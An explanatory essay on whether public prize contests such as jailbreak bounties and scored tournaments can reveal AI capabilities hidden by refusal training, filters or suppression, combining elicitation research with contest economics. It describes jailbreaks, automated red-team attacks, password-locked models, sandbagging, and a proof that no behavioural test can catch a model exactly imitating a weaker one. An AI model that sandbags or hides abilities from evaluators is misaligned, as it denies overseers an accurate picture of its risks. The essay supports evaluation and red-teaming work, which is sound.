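# Can public prize contests reliably surface capabilities hidden by post-training?

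## What it means for a capability to be hidden, and what a contest could show

A public prize contest for an AI model pays outsiders to get the model to do something it has not done in ordinary testing. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT. The prize may go to the first person to make it break a safety rule, or to the person who gets the highest score from it on a hard task. Developers and governments care about the results because a model's everyday answers are a poor guide to its abilities. A model that refuses to explain an attack on a computer network may still have the knowledge to do so, and one that fails a mathematics test may have failed because the questions were badly worded. Whether a contest can reveal such abilities depends first on why they were hidden.

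### Post-training, elicitation and latent capability

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and steers its outputs with rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning) to make it helpful, safe or otherwise well behaved. Bengio and colleagues also attribute a growing share of recent gains in ability to post-training, so the same stage may make a model better at programming and teach it to refuse certain programming requests.

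Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, having copies of the model criticise one another, and adding a scaffold. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. AISI estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, groups such techniques with fine-tuning as "post-training enhancements". This name can be confusing, because a tester may use a post-training enhancement to bring back an ability that the developer's post-training hid.

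*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful definitions of what "hidden" means. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs typical of the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For translating single French words into English, for example, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. If a reasonable prompt exists and the tester does not know it, the capability is hidden from that tester. The same capability can therefore be hidden from a government auditor and familiar to a hobbyist.

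"Latent capability" is a slightly wider term that covers anything a model can do under some input or after a small modification, but does not do when people ask in the ordinary way. Modification has to count because anyone who holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain it. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can be ambiguous evidence of a latent capability, because it is not always clear whether the extra training uncovered an ability or put one back.

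The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test reports and the best performance later obtained from the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of computer-security skill. GPT-4 Turbo at first scored 5% in one category of tasks. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it scored 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The original testers could not have calculated this gap from their own result. They would have needed the better scaffold, and with it they would have reported the higher score.

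### Four ways an ability stays out of sight

The simplest case is refusal, in which post-training has deliberately taught the model to recognise and decline certain requests. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which safety training hid dangerous abilities without removing them. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent, could still elicit those abilities. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, because the model may also decline tasks at which it would have failed.

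A filter can produce the same blank result. It is a separate program that reads the user's prompt or the model's answer and blocks it. Bengio and colleagues class filters, like the chat interface, as part of the system around the model, and post-training of the model plays no part in them. The model may have written a complete and competent answer that nobody outside the company saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can help evaluators tell these cases apart by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that never went through harmlessness training. Contestants who get only the finished product have neither aid. If they break it, both refusal training and the filters have failed, but if they don't, they can't tell from the result which of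 the two held.

A capability can also be hidden because performance is suppressed, meaning that the model tries the task, or appears to, but does worse than its weights would allow. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a natural example from Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Post-training can cause suppression on purpose, as when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only hides it, or trains a password-locked model, a test model that performs well only when the prompt contains a secret password. It can also cause suppression by accident. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model on a test), a lingering aversion to harmful tasks even in a helpful-only model, and a habit of imitating people where a nonhuman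 strategy would work better. The last of these probably owes more to pre-training on human writing. Suppression is awkward for a contest because a suppressed answer looks like one from a model that lacks the capability, whereas a refusal at least shows contestants where a capability might be hidden.

Finally, the tester may be at fault. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, calls such failures "spurious" and recommends fixing them before scoring the model. In one of its examples, a bug cuts off the task instructions. In another, the model submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of its allowance left. Most of these failures have nothing to do with post-training, but some do. METR's list includes mismatches between the behaviour that suits a commercial assistant and the behaviour that suits a test, such as describing how to do a job instead of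 doing it. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, because a little fine-tuning removes them. It calls failures with no obvious fix "real". METR describes this scheme as reasoned guesswork that it had not tested by experiment, and guesswork is least reliable for telling a suppressed ability from a real limitation.

Post-training causes refusal and much suppression, contributes somewhat to poor test results, and plays no part in filtering. These differences affect how to interpret contest results, because a jailbreak competition pays people to get past refusals and filters, while a performance prize mostly pays them to fix bad prompting and thin scaffolds. Entrants in either may find a suppressed ability by accident, but neither contest is designed to find one unless the organisers suspect it exists and write the rules accordingly.

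### Kinds of contest and levels of access

Most contests follow one of three designs. A first-break bounty pays the first person to reach a named target, commonly a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole set of forbidden requests. The result is roughly whether anyone reached the target, and when. In a ranked tournament, many people attack over a fixed period, and the organisers score their successes and pay the top places. This produces a large record of attempts, including failed ones if the organisers keep them. In the third design, the prize goes to the highest score on a measured task, which entrants pursue with prompts, scaffolds or sometimes retraining. Only this design yields a score that can be compared directly with the model's default score, so it is the best suited to measuring an elicitation gap. Any of the three can also be a planted contest, in which the organisers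 hide the target themselves and so know what there is to find.

The level of access entrants get to the model matters as much as the prize. At the lowest level, they can send prompts and read answers. At the next, they can also see activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it handles an input. At the highest, they have the full weights and can retrain or alter the model as they like. Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but their categories don't match these levels exactly. They class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data through a company's interface as grey-box access. They also allow a black-box tester to have a helpful-only model, so "prompts only" can describe quite different amounts of help.

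Their main complaint about black-box testing is that sampling cannot cover all possible inputs, so results depend on which techniques the tester tries. This increases the risk of a false negative, in which a dangerous capability goes undetected. Access to activations and fine-tuning lets testers find behaviour that sampling misses, and full access can uncover abilities that do not appear under questioning. But an evaluator with deep access could leak or reconstruct a company's secrets, and a company that guards its weights is unlikely to send them to anonymous entrants. Public contests on closed models are therefore likely to be limited to prompting, while for models whose weights anyone can download, organisers give up nothing by allowing full access. Contests may have an advantage in time, because they can run for much longer than some outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that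 two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had less than a week with it.

Contests that allow only prompting also have a limit in principle. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behaviour alone can detect a model that imitates a weaker one exactly. The proof assumes that the imitation holds on every input, and real suppression need not be that thorough. Against a model that did meet this assumption, larger prizes and cleverer prompts would not help, and testers would need another kind of access, such as access to its weights.

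### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

If a model completes a task, it can complete that task. Barnett and Thiergart build their account of evaluation on this plain fact: a demonstrated success is conclusive and sets a lower bound, a level of ability that the model is shown to reach at least. In symbols, let *A* be the best performance the model could give and let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the verified scores of *n* contest entries. Then

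*A* ≥ max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ),

and no matching inequality holds on the other side. Another entrant, another scaffold or another month might have raised the maximum. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release in numerous cases.

A reported find has to be verified as real before anything else about it is considered. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, with other models judging the outcomes. The judge scored 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes. One author then read every response that had passed and found none with usable harmful content, because the judge had been giving credit for neatly structured refusals. For GPT-4o, the success rate fell from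 61% to 46% after the same check. Only one person made these calls, so the exact rates are uncertain, though three automated graders using a published marking scheme agreed on which model was more vulnerable. A contest that relied on the judge's scores would have paid for many attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 that produced no usable harmful content.

A real success can also be wrongly credited to the model. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program and set a very small model to find them. It found all nine inside a pipeline with hand-built pattern detectors and checking tools, but without those parts it found none that a crash test could confirm. The result therefore belongs to the whole system rather than the model alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions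 is really a claim about a testing configuration. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that any score is an inference about ability and rests on assumptions about what it takes to be capable. Organizers of a performance prize would therefore need to publish the winning entry's code with its score. They would also need to rerun the entry on fresh tasks, since the best result among several hundred entries on a noisy test will be partly due to luck.

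A genuine winning jailbreak may still get a poor answer from a model that could have given a good one. Riegler and colleagues cite measurements by Nikolić and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by up to 92% after a jailbreak. Such an entry proves that the safeguard failed, but it establishes only a low minimum for the model's underlying ability.

Interpreting a contest that finds nothing requires knowing its recall, the share of the hidden abilities actually present that it finds. If a contest design is known to catch nine in ten abilities of some kind, an empty result is fair evidence that a model has none. If it catches only one in ten, an empty result is likely whether or not the model has any. Nobody knows the recall of an ordinary contest, because nobody knows what there was to find; planted contests exist largely to supply that figure. Bengio and colleagues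 warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, and that a testing team's make-up, instructions, tools and number of rounds all affect what it finds.

Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on a model's capabilities, at least under stated assumptions. For human misuse, it argues that if a hundred full-time contractors cannot get a dangerous result from a model, then lone terrorists, who are fewer and probably less skilled, should not be able to either. A large, well-paid group of contestants could take the contractors' place. But the bound would then apply to what such people can extract with the access they had and the methods available at the time, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the exercise as methods improve. Barnett and Thiergart accept the principle for misuse but doubt that current evaluations meet its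 conditions. Neither they nor Redwood Research treat a failed search as a measure of everything the model can do.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 on a task when testers simply ask it to do the task. In a prize contest, the best verified entry then gets the model to 55. Later, a laboratory with access to the weights lightly fine-tunes the same model, and it scores 70.

After the contest, the lower bound was 55 and the known elicitation gap was 35 points. Fine-tuning then raised the bound to 70 and the gap to 50, so the contest had closed 35 of the 50 points now known to have been hidden, or 70%. This assumes that fine-tuning revealed existing skill rather than teaching new skill. If 10 of the 50 points were new learning, only 40 were hidden and the contest found almost 88% of them. The 70% figure could just as easily be too high, because we don't know whether the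 model can score above 70. If its true best were 90, the contest would have closed half of a 70-point gap, and if it were 100, about 44% of an 80-point gap.

The choice of contest would also have changed the published result. If the organisers had offered a bounty for the first entry to score above 60, none of the same entries would have won it, and the organisers would have announced a failure on a model that could reach at least 70. If they had set the mark at 50, someone might have claimed the bounty with a 51, and the entry that scored 55 might never have been submitted.

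## What contest theory predicts about entry, effort and stopping

A bounty for scoring 60 can go unclaimed because nobody can reach 60, or because someone who could have reached it in a week gave up after an afternoon or never entered. Economists have studied how people decide whether to enter a contest and when to stop for decades, mostly to help firms and governments buy inventions, and three of their models are useful here. The simplest treats the winning entry as the best of many random tries, which suits a prize for the highest score. The second predicts how much each rival spends, which suits a ranked tournament. The third describes people searching for something that may not exist, and is the closest match for a first-break bounty.

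### The best of many tries

Suppose each entrant improves on a model's default score by a random amount, and that these gains follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the average gain is *m*, the expected best gain among *n* independent entrants is

*m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

The sum comes from ranking the entries from worst to best and adding up the average gaps between them. The worst of *n* entries averages *m*/*n*, the next averages *m*/(*n* − 1) more, and so on up to first place, which averages *m* more than second. The total is about 2.9*m* for 10 entrants, 5.2*m* for 100 and 7.5*m* for 1,000. If the average gain is 5 points, the winners would gain roughly 15, 26 and 37 points. The *n*th entrant adds *m*/*n* to the expected best, so the thousandth adds a hundredth as much as the tenth.

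Terwiesch and Xu's *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (2008) gets the same slow growth from a different distribution, the Gumbel, for which the expected best result rises with the natural logarithm of *n*. With either distribution, multiplying the field by ten adds about 2.3 units to the expected best result, whether the field grows from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000.

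Both distributions allow an entry to be arbitrarily good, but a contest's rules put the same ceiling on every entry. If entrants may only send prompts, and no prompt can get the model above 60 on some test, then the best of a million entries is at most 60, even if an hour of fine-tuning would take the model to 85. If the gains are spread evenly between zero and a ceiling *b*, the expected best with *n* entrants is *b* × *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 91% of the ceiling with 10 entrants and 99% with 100. Adding more entrants can then raise the expected best by only another 1% of the ceiling, and the organiser still learns nothing about what the model could do beyond the reach of prompts.

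Terwiesch and Xu prove that when solving a problem depends on what people already know, a large enough pool of outsiders beats in-house work only if the upper limit on their expertise is high enough. If that limit is too low, a sufficiently expert organiser does better alone. Their result concerns knowledge rather than access, but a developer that can retrain its own model has much the same advantage over entrants who can only prompt it.

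Entrants may also share a limit that the rules don't impose. They read the same forum posts and may use the same commercial model as an assistant, so their failures will be related. If each entrant's result is *G* + *E*, where *G* is common to everyone and *E* is the entrant's own, a thousand entrants give the organiser a thousand draws of *E* but only one of *G*, and adding more won't supply a trick they all lack.

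How much a crowd can add also depends on the kind of problem. In what Terwiesch and Xu call a trial-and-error project, nobody can predict how an attempt will turn out, but everyone can see the result before submitting. Four tries by one person and six by another are then worth as much as ten by a third. This favours open entry, but the organiser could also make all ten tries itself, and Terwiesch and Xu conclude that such a contest beats in-house work only if outsiders' tries are cheaper. When a problem depends on expertise, the pool may contain somebody who knows far more than the organiser. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study by Lakhani and colleagues (2007) of 166 scientific problems posted on InnoCentive, a company that runs prize contests for other firms, in which problems that attracted specialists from diverse fields were more likely to be solved. So if blindly varying prompts is enough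 to reveal a latent capability, a laboratory can probably find it with its own computers. A contest has more to offer when finding the capability takes knowledge that the laboratory's staff lack, such as how a specialist in an obscure trade would approach the task.

### How much each entrant spends

So far each entrant's quality has been a matter of chance. In practice people also decide how hard to work, and a large field of rivals is a reason not to bother. The usual starting point is a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Each entrant *i* spends *x*ᵢ in time, money or computing, and wins a prize worth *V* with probability

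*x*ᵢ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ).

An entrant who supplies a tenth of all the spending thus has a one-in-ten chance of winning. This holds exactly if spending buys independent tries and the best try wins, since every try is then equally likely to be the best.

An entrant keeps spending until another dollar raises the expected winnings by only a dollar. If the *n* − 1 rivals spend *x* each, this happens when *V*(*n* − 1)*x* divided by the square of total spending equals 1. In the symmetric case everyone spends the same, so the total is *nx*, and solving for *x* gives

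*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Terwiesch and Xu derive the same expression for trial-and-error projects. The table applies it to a $40,000 prize, with time valued at $50 an hour. The last row uses the prize money and turnout of one real jailbreak competition, treating the money as a single prize.

| Entrants | Each spends | Hours each | Total spending | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | 200 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
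| 10 | $3,600 | 72 | $36,000 | $400 |
| 100 | $396 | 8 | $39,600 | $4 |
| 464 | $86 | 1.7 | $39,914 | $0.19 |

As more people enter, total spending rises quickly towards the value of the prize and then levels off. Going from 10 entrants to 464 raises it by 11% but cuts each person's time from almost two working weeks to under two hours. This does no harm to a search made of short independent tries. But if nobody can find the ability without first working on a scaffold for thirty hours, none of the 464 entrants would get that far, even though they would put in more hours in total than a field of ten who all would.

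The $86 calculation assumes that entrants are equally able, pay the same for each unit of effort and want only money. It also assumes that they are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout. Finally, it assumes that they know the prize and the number of rivals, choose their effort once and pay nothing to enter.

With *n* entrants competing for prize money *V*, each entrant's expected profit is *V*/*n*². For 464 entrants and $40,000, that is 19 cents, so even a tiny cost of entry should keep most of them away. In Terwiesch and Xu's version, if each entrant must pay a fixed cost *f*, at most √(*V*/*f*) entrants can expect to break even. If reading the rules and setting up an account takes an hour worth $50, the limit is 28 people. The turnout of 464 is therefore evidence that many entrants either weren't in it for the money or misjudged their chances.

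Turnout is also hard to predict. Levin and Smith (1994) studied auctions in which identical potential bidders each decide at random whether to enter. The number who enter is often too large or too small, and sometimes zero. A prize contest without coordinated entry has the same problem, so an organiser who reports that nobody claimed a bounty should also say how many people tried.

Laboratory subjects also depart from the model in all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays and only the highest wins. Aycinena and Rentschler (2022), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, summarise the usual pattern: many people spend close to nothing, many others bid very aggressively, and average spending tends to be too high, so participants often lose money. If public contests resemble these auctions, almost no registrants may be close to the $86 average, because most would barely try and a small group would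 put in most of the effort.

### Prizes and entry limits

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) compares one large prize with several smaller ones in all-pay contests where luck plays no part in the outcome and each contestant knows only their own ability. A single prize brings out the most total effort if each further unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less. If effort gets steadily more costly, two or more prizes may do better. In the paper's example with three contestants, abilities spread evenly over a range and costs rising with the square of effort, the best split is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. The second prize encourages contestants of low and middling ability, who have little hope of coming first, while the most able ease off slightly.

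Their organiser wants the greatest total effort, whereas someone looking for a hidden ability mostly wants the best entry. For that aim, Terwiesch and Xu find that a single prize is best when entrants work by trial and error, but less clearly so when their expertise varies. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models identical entrants who pay for each random draw and submit their best one. Only the average prize and the payment to last place affect their behaviour, so it makes no difference how the organiser divides a fixed budget among the higher ranks. The case for several prizes thus depends on unequal entrants or rising costs of effort. A public contest is likely to have both, so a few lower prizes seem sensible, at least where the organiser also wants a broad record of attempts.

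Any fixed prize has the same weakness as the bounty set at 50, where an entrant who has reached 51 has no reason to continue. Terwiesch and Xu propose paying the winner a share of the winning entry's value instead. For trial-and-error problems, this gives the organiser a higher expected profit than a fixed sum, because extra effort raises both the chance of winning and the amount won. The advantage shrinks as the number of entrants grows, but in a small performance contest, paying for each point above the default score would probably draw more effort from entrants than a lump sum.

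The classic papers on entry recommend limiting it. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argues that free entry is not optimal because each researcher's effort falls as contestants join. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, find that the best number of competitors is two for a large class of contests, and they propose an auction for places that selects the most qualified. Terwiesch and Xu, by contrast, consider an organiser who cares only about the best entry. They find that free entry is always optimal in trial-and-error contests, and also optimal when entrants' expertise differs enough. They suggest that the organiser might also gain by paying part of the entrants' fixed costs, which an AI developer could do by giving entrants free use of the model.

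Under Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equations, if *N* entrants compete for a prize *W* and can make unlimited draws at cost *c* each, every entrant stops at the first draw in the top *Nc*/*W* of the distribution. Total spending then averages exactly *W*, whatever the size of the field. For a $40,000 prize and $50 draws, each of two entrants would wait for a draw in the top 0.25%, which takes 400 draws on average. Each of 464 entrants would accept any draw in the top 58%, usually after one or two draws. Both fields make about 800 draws in total. If draws are exponentially distributed, the expected winning entry is 7.5 times the average draw with two entrants and 7.3 times with 464. The advantage of having two entrants is about 3%, and a small chance that the larger field contains one unusually knowledgeable person would outweigh it.

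The result changes when a deadline or a cap on submissions limits how many draws each entrant can make. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that larger fields can then be best if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare results are worth far more than ordinary ones. A universal jailbreak is probably such a result. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also correct an error in Taylor's paper, where a missing term made it seem that more rivals always lower the standard at which an entrant stops. When draws are cheap and limited in number, more rivals raise that standard, though a large enough field still discourages everyone.

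People do seem to follow stopping rules. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, tested Taylor's model on 103 undergraduates, who paid for random numbers between 0 and 999 and won a prize if theirs was the highest in the group. Most stopped once they had a good enough number, as Taylor predicted, and average effort was close to the theory, though individuals varied widely. In short contests, the most active subjects had no time to make up for those who did little. In long contests with many rivals, they made up for them and sometimes did more than that, to the point where entrants could lose money. But every subject knew the odds of each draw and knew that high numbers existed, while someone looking for a hidden capability knows neither the odds of finding it nor whether it exists.

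### Searching for something that may not exist

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, model contests in which the goal itself may be impossible. Searchers begin with a probability *p*₀ that success is possible. If it is, each hour of full effort succeeds at a rate λ, and if it isn't, no amount of effort will. Failure is therefore bad news. After *t* hours without success, a lone searcher's belief has fallen to

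*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−λ*t*) / (*p*₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *p*₀).

An hour's work costs *c* and earns *p*(*t*) × λ × *w* on average, where *w* is the prize. The searcher quits when the belief *p*(*t*) falls to *c*/(λ*w*), at which point the cost equals the average earnings.

Suppose a searcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden ability. If the ability exists, the searcher finds it at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Time costs $50 an hour and the prize is $25,000. The searcher quits when the probability that the ability exists falls to 50/(0.01 × 25,000) = 0.2, which happens after about 139 hours without success. If the ability exists, the searcher has a 75% chance of finding it by then. In 200 such contests, suppose the ability exists in 100. After 139 hours, searchers have found it in 75 and are still looking in 125. The ability exists in 25 of those 125, so another hour of searching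 has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.01 × $25,000 = $50, which equals its cost.

With a prize of $10,000, the first hour is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000, or $50, which only equals its cost. A single minute without success would make further searching unprofitable, so the searcher never starts. From outside, this contest would look the same as one in which somebody had searched for 139 hours and failed. Raising the prize above $25,000 still helps, but with diminishing returns. A $50,000 prize supports 220 hours of searching and gives an 89% chance of finding an ability that exists, while $100,000 supports 294 hours and gives a 95% chance.

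Whether anyone searches depends as much on their expectations as on the prize. If the searcher had started with a belief of 0.2 instead of 0.5, they would not have searched for the $25,000 prize. At 0.1, the prize would have to exceed $50,000 for anyone to start. A contest meant to confirm that a model lacks an ability most experts already think it lacks would therefore need an especially large prize. The organiser could also pay people for their time.

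### What rivals and announcements change

Suppose a second, identical searcher joins, the first to succeed takes the whole $25,000, and the organiser announces any success at once. Each searcher learns from the other's silence as well as from their own failures, so their shared belief falls twice as fast and each quits after 69 hours. Together they put in the same 139 hours and have the same 75% chance of success. Halac and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of rivals, so a hundred searchers would each quit in under an hour and a half and be no more likely to find anything.

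The organiser could instead announce nothing until the deadline. If the first finder still takes the whole prize, secrecy discourages searching, because a searcher who has found nothing must worry that the rival has already succeeded and that further work is wasted. But if the organiser keeps quiet and divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeds by the deadline, the searchers persist for longer. The following figures come from solving Halac and colleagues' equations for the example.

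| Contest for a $25,000 prize | Hours each | Chance of finding an existing ability |
|---|---|---|
| One searcher | 139 | 75% |
| Two, successes public, first takes all | 69 | 75% |
| Two, successes hidden, first takes all | 58 | 69% |
| Two, successes hidden, equal shares | 92 | 84% |

Hidden equal sharing works because a searcher who has found nothing can still hope that the rival has succeeded, which would mean that the ability exists and that half the prize is still available. With a public leaderboard, the searcher can see that nobody has succeeded and loses that hope. With five searchers, the chance of a find rises to 88% under hidden equal sharing but stays at 75% under public winner-takes-all.

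Halac and colleagues show when each design is best among contests that pay earlier finders at least as much as later ones. Hidden equal sharing is best if a searcher who knew the ability existed would still work for a 1/*N* share of the prize, which in the example holds for up to five people. Public winner-takes-all is best if even half the prize would be too little to make that searcher work. This would require a prize under $10,000 and searchers more optimistic than those in the example. Between these cases, the organiser should stay silent until a certain number of people have succeeded, five in the example, and then announce that they have.

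Entrants may also announce their own successes. A successful searcher would like rivals to give up, but an announcement encourages them by proving that the ability exists, while also discouraging them by shrinking the share they can expect. Where hidden equal sharing is clearly best, the encouragement is stronger, so finders do better to keep quiet. Equal sharing has another weakness that the model leaves out, which is that one finder with three accounts could claim three shares. Organisers would therefore have to check who the entrants are.

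In this model an ability "exists" only if the searchers can find it by the means they have. If the rules allow only prompts, an ability that appears only after fine-tuning counts as nonexistent, and the 75% excludes it. If prompting can reach 60 in 100 hidden abilities of some kind, a contest that finds 75% of those has an overall recall of 45%. The constant find rate is also optimistic, because people try their best ideas first. Hour 130 is probably less productive than hour 3, and a searcher who knew this would quit sooner.

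### Hobbyists, reputation seekers and AI agents

All three models suit professionals who bill by the hour, but many entrants in public contests don't, perhaps most obviously hobbyists. Someone who enjoys the work may count an hour as costing $5. In the search example, this person would start for any prize above $1,000, and for $25,000 would continue for 389 hours, with a 98% chance of finding an existing ability. But few hobbyists would enjoy the work for that long. Their hourly cost is low for the first evenings and then climbs, which is the condition under which Moldovanu and Sela recommend several prizes. It may be more accurate to assume that hobbyists have a fixed amount of spare time than to apply any stopping rule. A hobbyist with 20 hours has only an 18% chance of finding an existing ability, but twenty of them would together have a 98% chance, provided their ideas were different.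 For hobbyists, then, the number of entrants and the variety of their ideas are likely to matter more than the size of the prize.

Reputation changes the value of winning. Terwiesch and Xu list status and altruism among the motives that drive open innovation generally, but treat prize contests as an exception driven by money. Public AI contests may combine these motives. If coming first in the $40,000 tournament also brought job offers worth $120,000, the Tullock formula would raise each of the 464 entrants' spending from $86 to $344. Prestige may also grow with the number of people beaten. If it grew in direct proportion, spending per entrant would stop falling as more people entered, and the usual case against open entry would fail. The organiser has some control over prestige because, as Halac and colleagues point out, a contest's rules can determine how successful entrants divide the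 publicity. However, people who want to be known for a jailbreak want to publish it early and under their own names. Doing so would undo the secrecy that hidden equal sharing depends on, and would show rivals how the jailbreak works as well as that one exists.

Using AI agents mainly changes the cost of an attempt. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model with unlimited draws, total spending equals the prize whatever a draw costs, so lower costs only increase the number of draws. A $40,000 prize buys about 800 draws at $50 each and 80,000 at 50 cents each. If gains are exponentially distributed, this would raise the expected winning entry by 4.6 times the average draw. The search model is also encouraging. Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour and is only a tenth as good as the person in the example. For the $25,000 prize, it would be worth running for about 3,200 hours, which a hundred copies could complete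 in a day and a half. If the ability exists, the agent would find it 96% of the time.

Those figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is less realistic for agents than for people. A hundred copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so most of the 80,000 attempts would probably repeat a much smaller number of ideas. When attempts take little effort, the organiser also has more of them to check, and checking can go badly wrong, as Riegler and colleagues found with an automated judge that credited refusals as successes. Organisers may respond by capping submissions. Entrants would then have a limited number of draws that each take little effort, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that in this setting more rivals can make each entrant choosier.

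When the search is pure trial and error, a contest is worth holding only if outsiders' tries cost less than the organiser's. Agents also make that less likely. A developer can run them against its own model without paying retail prices or hitting usage limits, so an outsider who brings only more agents adds little.

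## What software contests and bug bounties show about effort

If a developer can run its own agents more cheaply than outsiders can, a contest has to add something else, such as long effort by skilled people or ideas that nobody in the company has. Programming contests, scientific prize problems and bug bounties offer some of the best evidence on how much effort and how many new ideas a prize attracts, because their organisers have repeated them many times under similar rules and kept the results. The targets were ordinary software and laboratory problems rather than AI models.

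### Adding rivals at TopCoder

TopCoder runs regular online programming contests in which several hundred people have 75 minutes to write code for three problems. It divides them into "rooms" of up to 20, gives every room the same problems, and awards prizes by rank within the room. Room sizes vary for reasons unrelated to the problem or the prize, because entrants rarely divide evenly into twenties and some don't turn up. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used this variation to compare rooms working on the same problem. Their data covered 645 problems from TopCoder's upper division between 2001 and 2007, with 9,661 observations, each for one room on one problem. Automated tests scored each solution, with more points for faster ones, and the average score was 283.

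| Score | Change per extra rival | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the room | −4.6 | 0.7 |
| 90th percentile of individual scores | −9.4 | 1.8 |
| Best in the room, all problems | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Best in the room, problems from one field | −5.5 | 2.4 |
| Best in the room, problems mixing fields | +2.2 | about 1.9 |

A change of less than about twice its standard error could easily be chance. Increasing the number of contestants from 15 to 20 lowers the average score by about 23 points, or 8%, which fits the prediction that people try less hard as their odds worsen. The best score hardly changes, because each extra contestant also adds another chance of a very good solution.

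The last two rows separate routine problems from uncertain ones. TopCoder's designers label each problem with the fields of knowledge it draws on, and about half the problems have a single label and a standard solution method. One of these asked how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball tactics mixed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Extra rivals made even the best solution worse on single-field problems, but seem to have improved it slightly on mixed ones. The +2.2 for mixed problems is the sum of two published estimates, and its standard error here, which treats the two kinds of problem as separate samples, is large enough that the gain could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of problem is more certain than the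 gain on mixed ones.

If any of several well-known prompts would reveal a latent capability, finding it is like the card problem, and a crowd adds little to the search. The case for a crowd is stronger when nobody knows which approach will work. But 99% of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the results are weak evidence about a field of 500. Because the time was fixed at 75 minutes, "effort" here means concentration rather than hours worked, and the data cannot show whether people in a month-long contest would give up after the first evening.

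### Who tries harder when the field grows

Adding competitors to a contest can improve some people's performance and worsen others', which an average would hide. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 TopCoder contestants in 755 rooms with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007, when TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random. TopCoder rates contestants' skill from their past results. When a room grew from 17 people to 19, the least skilled scored about the same, those in the middle scored worse, and roughly the top 5% scored better.

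Their explanation is that a middling contestant has many near-equals, so each newcomer lowers an already small chance of winning. A very strong contestant can usually win without much effort, but has reason to work harder when there are more rivals. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It corrects mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's argument that every entrant makes less effort as the field grows, and shows that some highly expert entrants may work harder.

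It is less clear how much the best result improves as contests grow. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti fitted a model to their data and simulated rooms growing from 14 people to 25. The average score fell by 41 points while the maximum rose by 386, or about 35 points per added rival over a contest of three problems. The earlier comparison of real rooms found no detectable rise of that size in the top score, and the simulation extends beyond the room sizes in the data. There is good evidence that the best people respond well to competition, but the 386-point gain is best treated as a rough extrapolation.

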